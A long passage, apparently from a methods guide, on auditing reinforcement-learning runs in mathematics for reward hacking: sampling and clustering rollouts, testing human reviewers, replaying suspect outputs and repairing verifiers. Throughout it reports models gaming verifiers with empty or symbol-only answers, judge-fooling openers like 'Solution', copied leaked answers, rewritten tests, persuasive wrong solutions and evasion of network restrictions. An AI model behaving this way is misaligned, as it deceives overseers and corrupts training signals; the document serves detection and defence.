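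The shared cause may still be harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put a box around the final answer because Math-Verify checked for one. The pass rate then rises on every kind of problem, because correct answers that previously failed now pass. A reader can recognise this after reading a few rollouts.

The next priority is problems with doubtful reference answers whose pass rates have risen. Sound reasoning does not lead to a wrong reference, so if the reference is wrong, the model has either learned to produce the error or found a way past the verifier. A high pass rate does not show that the reference is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct references with the model's own most common wrong answer. A Llama model's reward curve on competition problems looked nearly the same regardless of how many references were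 corrupted, because the model learned the wrong answers.

An auditor can look for doubtful reference answers by adapting the method in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), which comes closer than other published mathematics work to using pass-rate histories in this way. For each problem, the method tracks the model's most common answer and fits a straight line to that answer's share of the rollouts over time. It replaces the reference with this answer if the share is rising, the answer stays the same from one update to the next, and the answer differs from the reference. A later version in *DE-Venus* (2026) also requires the new answer to reach a minimum reliability and to beat the reference by a set margin.

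That method treats an answer that is becoming more common as probably correct, whereas an auditor treats a rising pass rate as suspicious. The two views are compatible. An answer that contradicts the reference normally earns no reward, so if it spreads anyway, it does so for some other reason, often because it is mathematically correct. But an answer that earns rewards will spread whether it is right or wrong.

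### Reading only what has just begun to pass

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) also looked for change, but examined only what the verifier had newly begun to accept. It covered medical and scientific questions, not mathematics. Each question had its own rubric, a list of criteria for the answer. A language model acting as verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited.

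Every 25 training iterations, the model answered the same 300 test questions in its field. A criterion counted as newly credited if the verifier accepted it after rejecting it at the previous checkpoint. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers, and a new credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected the criterion.

With GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier showed about the same rise as the original model.

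Counting only new credits matters because including older ones obscures the change. Suppose the verifier credits 1,000 criteria at one checkpoint, 100 of them wrongly, and 50 more at the next, 30 of them wrongly. The overall share of wrong credits rises only from 10 to 12.4 percent, although 60 percent of the new credits are wrong.

The absolute percentages need some caution. A borderline criterion can pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next just because the model worded its answer differently, and it counts as new each time it passes again. Verifiers probably also make the most mistakes on borderline criteria, so the rise over time is better evidence than the starting level. The graders were models too and may share blind spots with the verifier, although they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Each setting had a single run.

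For mathematics, the natural equivalent is a problem that had no accepted rollouts before and has some now. If the earlier sample is small, this rule selects many problems by chance. At a true pass rate of 5 percent, 44 percent of problems have no success in 16 rollouts, and 56 percent have at least one in the next 16. About 2,460 of the 10,000 problems would therefore look newly solved when nothing had changed. Requiring no successes in 64 earlier rollouts cuts this to about 210. The auditor can review those in order of the size of the rise, largest first.

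### Finding answers of an unfamiliar form

An auditor cannot tell from pass rates what the verifier accepted, and needs a log of the exact string the verifier compared with the reference. That string can differ from what a reader would take to be the answer. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the judge received the contents of the last non-empty box, or the last 1,000 characters of the rollout if there was no box. When a rollout consisted of a single "{", the judge therefore received that character as the answer.

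A program then reduces each string to a form:

| Form | Example if the reference is 3/4 | Possible fault if the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 1 | rounding, or too wide a tolerance |
| Fraction or decimal | 0.75 | none, if the values are equal |
| Set | {3/4, 4/3} | a test for membership instead of equality |
| Several candidates | 3/4 or 4/3 | a match with any one candidate counts |
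| Prose | The answer is correct | a model-based verifier believes the claim |
| Empty, or only symbols | { | unreadable input counts as a match |

The program should also have a class for everything else, since a new exploit may not fit the list. The order of the tests can change the label. Lyu and colleagues checked for markup before checking what it enclosed, so a verdict in bold type counted as markup rather than prose. Their rules correctly classified all 6,123 examples in a collection of known tricks and flagged none of 12,500 ordinary solutions. Two people labelled 150 outputs without seeing the program's labels and agreed with it every time.

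Next, the auditor compares each form's frequency with its frequency at an early checkpoint. Suppose decimals rose from 200 to 260 among 1,000 accepted rollouts, and prose rose from 0 to 12. Adding one half to each count, a standard way to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 1.3 for decimals and 25 for prose. Ranking by ratio puts prose first, although decimals gained five times as many rollouts.

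The early checkpoint matters because a strange habit can look normal once it is everywhere. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in judges for instruction-following and health questions, then tested automated detectors on six runs with known exploits. Monitors that looked at each checkpoint separately missed three of the six, while a model that could move between early and late checkpoints and count suspicious phrases found all six.

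The auditor also compares the form of each answer with that of its reference. Twelve prose answers may be fine if the questions ask for an explanation, but someone should read them straight away if all twelve references are integers. When the answer and the reference are both plain integers, a program can list every accepted pair that differs.

A new form of answer isn't necessarily an exploit. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a run on database queries in which a format that the final evaluation rejected appeared in none of the first 400 rollouts but 391 of the last 400. The judge failed to penalise the format, but the average reward did not rise as it spread. In one of Wang's GSM8K runs, the marker "####" before the final answer appeared in most rollouts up to step 50 and then almost vanished. The model exploited its judge in that run, but with fluent wrong solutions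 unrelated to the marker.

### Clustering, then reading one or two of each

Within each form, similar strings should be grouped together. A simple method is to replace every number with a placeholder, so that "12 or 15" and "3 or 8" fall into one cluster. Exploits that appear only in the reasoning require grouping whole rollouts. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) sorted the outputs of a model that cheated on programming tests into 64 clusters. Without any labels for cheating, the method put reasoning about two of the tricks into clusters of their own.

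Clusters also make inconsistent verdicts easy to spot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a search for identical or nearly identical solutions that received different grades. In mathematics, two rollouts on the same problem should get the same reward if the verifier compares the same string from each. If they don't, either the verifier is unstable or its verdict depends on something else in the text.

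Reading one or two rollouts from each cluster can save a lot of work. By the detection formula, finding an exploit in 0.1 percent of rewarded rollouts takes about 3,000 random readings. If the exploit fills a whole cluster, one reading from that cluster is enough, with a second in case the reader misses it the first time. If the cluster is mixed and only a tenth of its rollouts contain the exploit, two random readings have a 19 percent chance of finding it, so large clusters need more readings or finer sorting.

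Lyu and colleagues offer a way to choose which clusters to read first. They multiplied the share of the starting model's outputs that had a given form by the share of problems on which the judge accepted that form. This product, which they call exposure, gives the expected number of rewarded rollouts of that form per training step. In all 12 main runs with an exploit, the model first exploited the form with the highest exposure, whereas the form that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. No form spread from an exposure below 1.92 rewarded rollouts per 256-rollout step.

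The logs of those runs contained many examples to read, because each exploited form had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its takeover counted as having begun. At an exposure of 1.92, the form would make up about 3.6 percent of the accepted rollouts on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all rollouts. An auditor would need to read 83 rollouts chosen at random to find it, but only one or two from the right cluster.

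The researchers planted these exploits by fine-tuning, however, because only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model had any of the 14 forms under study. Without planting, no exploit appeared within 300 steps. The detectors were also set up in advance to find these forms. The experiment shows that such forms become common enough to see, but it didn't test whether a reader would notice an unknown one.

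No published mathematics run appears to have chosen rollouts for human reading by jumps in pass rate or by clusters of answer forms. Huang and colleagues found that their verifier accepted single symbols and gibberish. Counting answer forms should have exposed these, but they detected the problem with an oracle grader. In at least one case, odd-looking output did lead people to an exploit, when the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced unusual Lean proofs.

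### Exploits that slip past both methods

An exploit that grows slowly may never produce a jump between neighbouring checkpoints. In one run by Wang and colleagues, a rewarded formatting habit took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring outputs. Comparing each checkpoint with the start of the run, as well as with the previous checkpoint, mostly solves this problem, but it doesn't show when the exploit began. One of their detectors relied mainly on the first and last checkpoints and put the start of an exploit at step 631, although it had begun around step 116. They advise measuring a suspected habit at widely spaced checkpoints and then looking closely where it rises.

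Sampling by jumps in pass rate or by unfamiliar answers can miss exploits that are present from the first step. Xin found a checker that accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or more, and it does so throughout a run. Problems affected by this flaw have high pass rates from the start, and their wrong answers are integers like the right ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through, and the amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat. The remedy is to attack the verifier before training, as in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which feeds generated answers to both a faulty checker and a stricter one and records where they disagree.

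The hardest exploits to flag are wrong answers that look ordinary. In one of Wang's examples, the model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer. In another run, the wrongly accepted answers averaged 186 tokens (word fragments) and the others 183. The share of a small model's test answers that one judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent in 150 steps, while the share that were right fell from 33 to 25 percent. Wang's judges did not see the reference answers. Where a reliable reference exists, listing the accepted integers that differ from it would catch the 31, but proofs and answers in words can't be checked this way.

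The rubric study gives another reason to be cautious about sampling by novelty. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by the kind of mistake the verifier had made, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The number of mistakes rose during training, but the mix of kinds hardly changed.

### Why a random sample stays in the plan

Jump flags and form clusters can only find exploits that change a pass rate or an answer's form. A random sample of rewarded rollouts can include other exploits too, because every rewarded rollout has the same chance of being read. The sample also tests the targeting rules, because if readers find an exploit in an unflagged rollout, the auditor knows the rules have a gap and can use that rollout to write a new rule.

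Targeted sampling makes the random sample smaller and therefore less sensitive. If half of 300 readings go to targeted rollouts, auditors can reliably find only exploits that occur in at least 2 percent of rewarded rollouts from the random half, compared with 1 percent if all 300 were random. I think that is usually a good trade, because they can find far rarer exploits in the targeted half.

The auditor also needs the random half to estimate overall prevalence. Exploits are overrepresented among flagged rollouts, as they are among rollouts from hard problems, so the auditor should weight flagged rollouts the same way, by their share of all rewarded rollouts.

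## Reading a rollout and the mistakes reviewers make

A reviewer reads each sampled rollout to decide what, if anything, is wrong with it. A reviewer who already knows that the verifier accepted the answer may look for reasons to agree, so it is safer to start with the problem and its reference answer, then check what the verifier compared, judge the answer, and read the reasoning last.

Take an invented problem. A rectangle's sides are whole numbers of centimetres, its perimeter is 34 cm and its diagonal is 13 cm. What is its area in square centimetres? The reference answer is 60. Suppose the model writes this, also invented, and puts 60 in a box:

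> The two sides add up to 17. A square with this perimeter has sides of 8.5 and an area of 72.25, so the area must be a little smaller. Taking the diagonal into account, the area is 60.

### The problem and its reference answer

The reader solves the problem before opening the reference or the rollout. Here the sides a and b satisfy a + b = 17 and a² + b² = 169. Squaring the sum gives 289 = 169 + 2ab, so the area ab is 60, and the reference is right. If a problem is too hard to solve, the reader can often still test the reference, for example by substituting it into the original equation.

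Faulty problems are common enough to justify checking for them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level experts judged 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. About 3 percent of the problems had a wrong reference answer or a statement that nothing could satisfy. In two of these cases, the model that screened the solutions flagged the answering model's odd steps as cheating, when an impossible problem had caused them.

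Reviewers must also be allowed to skip problems they can't judge. Mang and colleagues told their annotators to discard any problem beyond their expertise, and they dropped five. One relied on a missing diagram. The other four were too hard for the annotators or had solutions they weren't sure they understood.

### The answer, before the reward

Next, the reader looks up the exact string that the verifier compared with the reference, which is "60" in the example. This takes seconds and catches rollouts whose text reaches one answer while the last box contains another.

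The reader then records whether that string is a correct answer, still without seeing the reward. If the auditor shuffles the sample's unrewarded rollouts in with the rewarded ones, the reader cannot assume that every rollout earned a reward. Ren and colleagues also shuffled their solutions and hid the screening model's verdicts from the experts. They withheld the reference answers from their automatic judges so that the judges would not count an answer as a shortcut just because it was wrong.

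Comparing the reader's judgment with the reward then reveals both false positives and wrongly rejected answers.

### The step that carries the result

Reviewers who mark every slip in the reasoning will flag many honest solutions. Ren and colleagues used a model to check, step by step, 109 correct answers reached by shortcuts and 117 reached honestly. It flagged 53 percent of the honest solutions for local slips and passed 14.7 percent of the shortcuts, since a shortcut can consist entirely of valid steps.

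It is better to find the step that the answer depends on and redo it. In the example, this step is "taking the diagonal into account", which can't be redone because the rollout contains no calculation with the diagonal. The earlier steps are correct but show only that the area is at most 72.25.

Redoing the step matters most when the text describes work that never happened. In one solution that Ren and colleagues examined, the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The screening model accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In other solutions, the model called the decisive formula "known" or dismissed a failed check as probable rounding error. Reviewers can start checking at phrases like these.

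The reader also checks whether the solution uses every condition in the problem. The example rollout mentions the diagonal but never uses its length. If the diagonal were √145 cm, the sides would be 8 and 9 and the area 72, yet every line before the final number could stay the same. The rollout doesn't use the whole-number condition either, but that omission is harmless because the correct derivation doesn't need it.

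Some errors do not count against a rollout. Mang and colleagues' grading instructions excluded mistakes that the model later corrects, such as writing 1 + 1 = 3 and then fixing it. A slip in a final check also does not undermine a result that was soundly derived.

### Choosing a label

A sound, ordinary rollout needs no label. For the rest, the reader chooses among four kinds of finding: an accepted wrong answer, a right answer with bad reasoning, a wrong reference, or strange output that was correctly rewarded. If none clearly fits, the reader labels the rollout "unclear". The reader also copies the line that decided the label so that a second reader can check it.

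The invented rollout is a right answer with bad reasoning, so it does not count as a verifier error.

That label describes only what the model wrote, but the model may have worked out the area without showing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Mang and colleagues had trouble judging OpenAI's o4-mini because it often shortened or cut off its reasoning. When a step is missing but easy to fill in, "unclear" may be the fairest label.

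*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a similar scheme with models as judges. Two models independently graded 239 rollouts that had correct answers, labeling each one rigorous, mostly rigorous, wrong or not sure. A flaw made a solution "wrong" only if the result depended on it. The judges reached consensus on 228, and a further model pass and manual review settled the other 11. Human readers could use the same labels.

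When some cases are unclear, the auditor should report the share of exploits as a range. If readers find 3 exploits and 6 unclear cases in 300 rollouts, the observed share is between 1 and 3 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

### Miracle steps and other unsound right answers

The leap to 60 in the invented rollout is a miracle step, a type of flaw that Mang and colleagues described. To find out how common such flaws are, they collected 680 solutions from their small model, four for each of 170 problems. A stronger model drafted a list of flaw types. Four doctoral students, using web search and language models, then judged whether each solution was unsound and, if so, which type of flaw it had.

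Miracle steps accounted for 21 of the 131 flaws in the published tally. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was ignoring a condition on an operation, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another 21 were generalisations from a few cases, and 18 were unproved assumptions, such as that a triangle was equilateral.

In a related count, annotators judged 152 (38 percent) of the same model's 403 right answers unsound. This figure is a poor measure of reward hacking because it includes omissions that would lose a student only a mark or two. If miracle steps made up the same share of flaws in both counts, they occurred in about 6 percent of right answers.

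Some unsound solutions look complete. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. The problem gives the point after six rounds and asks for the starting point. The model treated each operation as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because two rounds bring any point back to where it started. With five rounds, the same method would usually give the wrong point. A reader who knows the final answer is right could easily miss the error.

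Stronger models make such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues gave leading 2025 models 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On olympiad problems, the figures in *Right Is Not Enough* imply that at most about half of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

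Ren and colleagues report newer figures from a panel of model judges that they calibrated against their experts. The panel flagged shortcuts in 0.5 percent of solutions to easy mathematics problems, 38.3 percent of solutions to competition problems and 41.3 percent of solutions to the hardest set. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers.

Ren and colleagues define a shortcut more broadly than an auditor needs. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the solution still proves the answer if the primality tests were right, because a number has only one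 factorisation into primes. An auditor should pass it, because an audit checks whether the reasoning establishes the answer.

### Testing readers with planted exploits

The detection formula requires a value for reviewer sensitivity, s. To estimate s, the auditor mixes known exploits and known sound rollouts into the sample, in the same format as the rest, without telling the reviewers which they are.

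Suppose the readers catch 14 of 20 planted exploits. The estimate of s is then 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 88 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, a 95 percent chance of detection requires 427 readings if s is 70 percent, about 650 if it is 46 percent, and about 340 if it is 88 percent. Catching 70 of 100 planted exploits would narrow the interval to between 60 and 79 percent.

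The choice of exploits can matter more than their number. Suppose 10 of the 20 were lone punctuation marks and the readers caught all of them, while the other 10 were fluent solutions with one false step and the readers caught 4. The overall catch rate of 70 percent then describes neither type, so the auditor should report 100 percent and 40 percent separately.

Human reviewers rarely need to be tested on the crudest exploits. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, describes submissions that only restated the problem and added an error message. Human graders gave all of them zero, while model judges tended to be lenient with empty or irrelevant proofs. Planting many such examples would mostly inflate the estimate of s. Correct solutions with one number altered, like those Taşaltı and colleagues gave to model judges, are a harder test. Wrong answers from the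 run itself are also useful, especially those caused by a small arithmetic slip.

Planted exploits can also make readers more alert than usual. With 20 planted among 320 rollouts, readers meet one every 16 rollouts on average, and they may search less carefully when the real rate is one in a thousand.

The sound rollouts are there to measure false alarms, which can easily outnumber real findings. If 1 percent of 300 rollouts contain exploits, readers who catch 70 percent of them find about two. If they also flag 5 percent of the sound rollouts, they raise about 15 false alarms, and only one flag in eight is real. Someone has to check every flag, and after clearing seven false alarms they may dismiss the real exploit too.

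Two readers working independently provide another way to estimate how many exploits reviewers miss. Suppose one finds 12 confirmed exploits and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reader caught 8 of the first reader's 12, which suggests that the second reader catches about two thirds of all exploits. If those 10 findings are two thirds of the total, there are about 15 exploits. Together the readers found 14, so they probably missed about one. This calculation assumes that their misses are unrelated, so it will underestimate the number missed if both tend to overlook the same trick. It also needs a fair number of findings, so it helps little when exploits are rare.

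### Why agreement is not enough

Reports on human checks often give Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. If o is the share of cases on which they agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, kappa is (o − e)/(1 − e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

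When exploits are rare, two readers will agree on nearly all rollouts by chance. Suppose they judge 300 rollouts. Both flag the same one, the first reader flags two others, and the second flags three more. They agree on 295 of the 300, or 98 percent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28 because they agree on one of the six rollouts that either of them flagged.

Even a high kappa is weak evidence about exploits if the sample contains none. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers as matching or not matching the reference. To justify this, they had two people judge 200 of the answers, 50 from each of four datasets. Kappa was 0.933, but it measured how well GPT-4o agreed with the annotators, not how well the two annotators agreed with each other.

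For *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues judged 500 answers themselves, 100 from each of five test sets, and settled the labels by majority vote. They compared these labels with the verdicts of several model-based verifiers. Separately, they gave the verifiers ten responses with no content, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:", as answers to questions from the same test sets.

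| Verifier | Kappa with human labels | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The top two verifiers, GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B, agreed with people equally well, but GPT-4o accepted far more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues had trained Master-RM-7B to reject such text. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as the top two but accepted two thirds of the empty responses.

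The 500 answers came from a model trying to solve the problems, so they tested whether a verifier can match ordinary answers to references, not whether it can detect exploits. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a human reader catches exploits. If a reader misses the only two exploits in a set of 200 rollouts, the reader's accuracy falls by just one percentage point. An audit should therefore report agreement on ordinary rollouts and sensitivity to planted exploits separately.

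Mang and colleagues' check is more relevant to unsound reasoning, because it included many flawed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their annotators on 88 percent of 859 solutions with right answers. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had judged unsound. It also flagged 93 that they had judged sound, almost a quarter of its flags. The annotators may have missed flaws in some of these, but it is hard to tell because Mang and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

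### Persuasive wrong answers

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward approximates human approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the output, allowing up to 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program.

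Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their wrong output. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one of two experiments on reading questions, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

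The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. After training, the model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, usually three to five, and the programs often passed them all. The payment scheme also discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure. Readers who can answer "unclear" might make fewer of these mistakes.

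The models in that experiment are now old, and neither task was mathematics. For an audit, its most useful result may be that training on true correctness produced wrong answers that misled people far less often. A rule-based verifier that compares only final answers likewise gives no reward for persuasive writing. A model-based verifier that reads the whole solution can reward it, and text that raises the verifier's score may also persuade a person. Reviewers therefore need more time per rollout in runs that use a verifier of this kind.

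Ren and colleagues provide more recent evidence from solutions written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The false claim of a primality check came from this set. Another solution stated a formula as known, tested it on three small cases and applied it to 1,038 points on a circle. The final panel of model judges missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that the experts had identified, but only about a quarter of those in mathematics.

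That comparison treats the experts' labels as correct, so it cannot show how often the experts were fooled. Only one expert labelled each solution. The experts later reviewed their own labels, but someone who has accepted a false claim may well accept it again. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their paid evaluators. The planted exploits should therefore include persuasive wrong solutions, and readers should have enough time to redo the decisive calculation.

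## Confirming a suspected exploit and responding to it

A suspicious rollout may be a one-off verifier error or the first sign of an exploit that training is already making more common. The auditor can usually find out which with a few quick tests, and should run them before anyone changes the verifier or stops the run.

### Replaying the rollout and cutting it down

The auditor first reruns the verifier on the logged output, with the same code and settings as in the run. A rule-based verifier should return the same verdict every time. If it doesn't, the cause may be the surrounding software, such as Math-Verify missing from one machine. A model-based verifier can return different verdicts on the same output, so the auditor should score it perhaps 20 times and record how often it passes.

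Next, the auditor replaces the final answer with an obviously wrong number and leaves the rest unchanged. If the verifier rejects the edited rollout, the reward depended on the original answer, and the auditor should check the reference answer. If the verifier still accepts it, the reward comes from something else in the text.

The auditor finds the part of the rollout that triggers the exploit by deleting half of the text, running the verifier on the rest, and repeating this as long as the verifier accepts what is left. If the exploit is in one place, about ten halvings reduce a 1,000-word rollout to a single word.

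In the collapsed training run that led Zhao and colleagues to their list of empty responses, the model's outputs had already shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then tried even shorter inputs. On one set of competition problems, a purpose-built verifier accepted a single blank space 66.8 percent of the time. They also tested translations of the opener. On a set of general questions, the judge from the collapsed run accepted "Solution" 69 percent of the time, its Chinese equivalent 68 percent and its Spanish equivalent 31 percent. An auditor who searched the logs only for the English word could miss these variants.

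### Trying the pattern on unrelated problems

In a transplant test, the auditor submits the stripped-down pattern as the answer to unrelated problems and counts how often the verifier accepts it. The auditor also submits an ordinary wrong answer to the same problems as a baseline.

Huang and colleagues ran a transplant test on 471 mathematics problems with 13 types of pattern, including the two that had appeared in their own training run, lone symbols such as "{" and long stretches of gibberish. The verifier from that run accepted lone symbols on 29.5 percent of the problems and gibberish on 10.6 percent. The model they had built this verifier from also accepted both, on 23.6 and 20.8 percent of the problems, yet a training run that used it showed no sign of an exploit. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. A transplant test can therefore confirm that a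 verifier is faulty, but checking whether training exploited the fault requires the logs.

A failed transplant is harder to interpret. The checker that accepts off-by-one answers does so only when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, so a test on problems with small answers would miss the fault. Some of the test problems should resemble the original in the size and form of their answers. If the pattern is tried on 60 such problems and fails on all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 percent on its success rate for similar problems.

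### When the answer is right but its source is suspect

Replaying a rollout cannot settle a case in which the answer is correct. The auditor needs to know how the model got the answer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books, and its prompt contained the correct answer, 48. The model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96.

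To confirm such copying, the researchers replaced the planted answer with a wrong one and let the model try again. This change makes the model get the problem wrong only if it copies the answer rather than working it out. An auditor who suspects a leak can do the same with any part of the prompt that might contain the answer.

They also devised a test for cases where nobody knows the source. It cuts the reasoning off at successive points, makes the model answer immediately, and averages the reward over five attempts at each point. Honest solutions tend to earn the reward only near the end of the reasoning, whereas a shortcut earns it early. In one mathematics experiment, the test separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, and did much better than a large model that read the reasoning. An early correct answer still needs checking, because the problem may be easy or the model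 may remember it from earlier training.

### Checking the same output on an equivalent task

Isomorphic perturbation testing, from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), checks one output twice, on the original task and on a version with the same logical structure but different names. The model does not need to make a second attempt.

The tasks are logical rule induction, not mathematics. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that separates them. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper rule is that trains with a red car go east. The shortcut is to write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. An ordinary verifier accepts both because it checks only whether the output assigns the right direction to each train.

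The second check renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 no longer applies to anything. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the second.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 |
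|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 0 |

Some of the shortcuts would be easy for a reader to miss. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train goes east if it has a certain car, but then listed individual cars one by one.

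Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The table only partly supports this, because OLMo-3 32B had such training and took no shortcuts, and the OpenAI models' training methods are presumed. Stronger evidence comes from their training experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as the verifier and the other with the renamed check. The two scores separated around step 250 with the ordinary check and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, but stayed together with the renamed check.

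Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to mathematics. The test does not carry over directly to problems whose answer is a single number. Renaming the sides of a rectangle leaves its area at 60, so a guessed 60 passes both checks. The test suits answers meant to hold generally, such as a formula in n, which the auditor can test at values of n that do not appear in the problem.

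### Searching the logs and dating the exploit

Once the auditor has confirmed a pattern, they can search every logged rollout for it and its variants. The search also needs testing, since a rule that is too narrow will miss cases without warning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a miss outside mathematics. Anthropic was looking for evaluations in which a model had broken into real computer systems after getting internet access by mistake. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI agent that selected the transcripts had overlooked some with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass that used little compute flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for traces such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed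 those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

An auditor can do the same by running a quick filter first and then carefully reading the rollouts it catches. The filter should catch the known examples. Reading a few hundred random rollouts that it did not catch will show whether it misses many others.

The search should include rejected rollouts, since they hold any failed early attempts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The models first replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems, and later went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always passed. A search of only the rewarded rollouts would have missed the early attempts and dated the exploit to this later stage. The auditor should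 therefore record the first attempt, the first rewarded attempt and the step at which the exploit began to spread.

### Why a targeted count is not a prevalence

Suppose the run has 200,000 rewarded rollouts and the search flags 2,000 of them. A reader checks 100 of the flagged rollouts and confirms that 80 are exploits. This suggests that about 80 percent of the flagged rollouts are exploits. If the search missed few exploits, the rate across all rewarded rollouts is about 0.8 percent, so reporting 80 percent as the rate for the run would overstate it by a factor of about 100.

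The flagged rollouts are 1 percent of the total, so they contribute 0.8 percentage points to the prevalence. The exact binomial interval for 80 in 100 is 71 to 87 percent, so the contribution is between 0.71 and 0.87 points. If the reader also checks 300 random unflagged rollouts and finds no exploits, the rate among all unflagged rollouts could still be up to 1 percent. The overall prevalence is therefore between about 0.7 and 1.9 percent.

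Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives rates with a clear denominator. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process and had a model summarise them and rate each summary for concerning behaviour. Researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The model in training tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of all episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Because attempts and successes can have different rates, a report should also say which it counts. Both figures are estimates based on the summaries, and the true rates would be higher if the summarising model missed cases.

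### Repair, remove or return

Repairing the verifier and continuing the run uses the fewest resources when the fault is narrow and the exploit is still rare. The model keeps what it has learned, and the exploit stops earning rewards. To repair their verifiers, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 of the 160,000 training examples, had a model write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. The retrained verifiers accepted almost none of the empty test responses, although none of the test phrases had appeared in the new data. They left phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, for later work.

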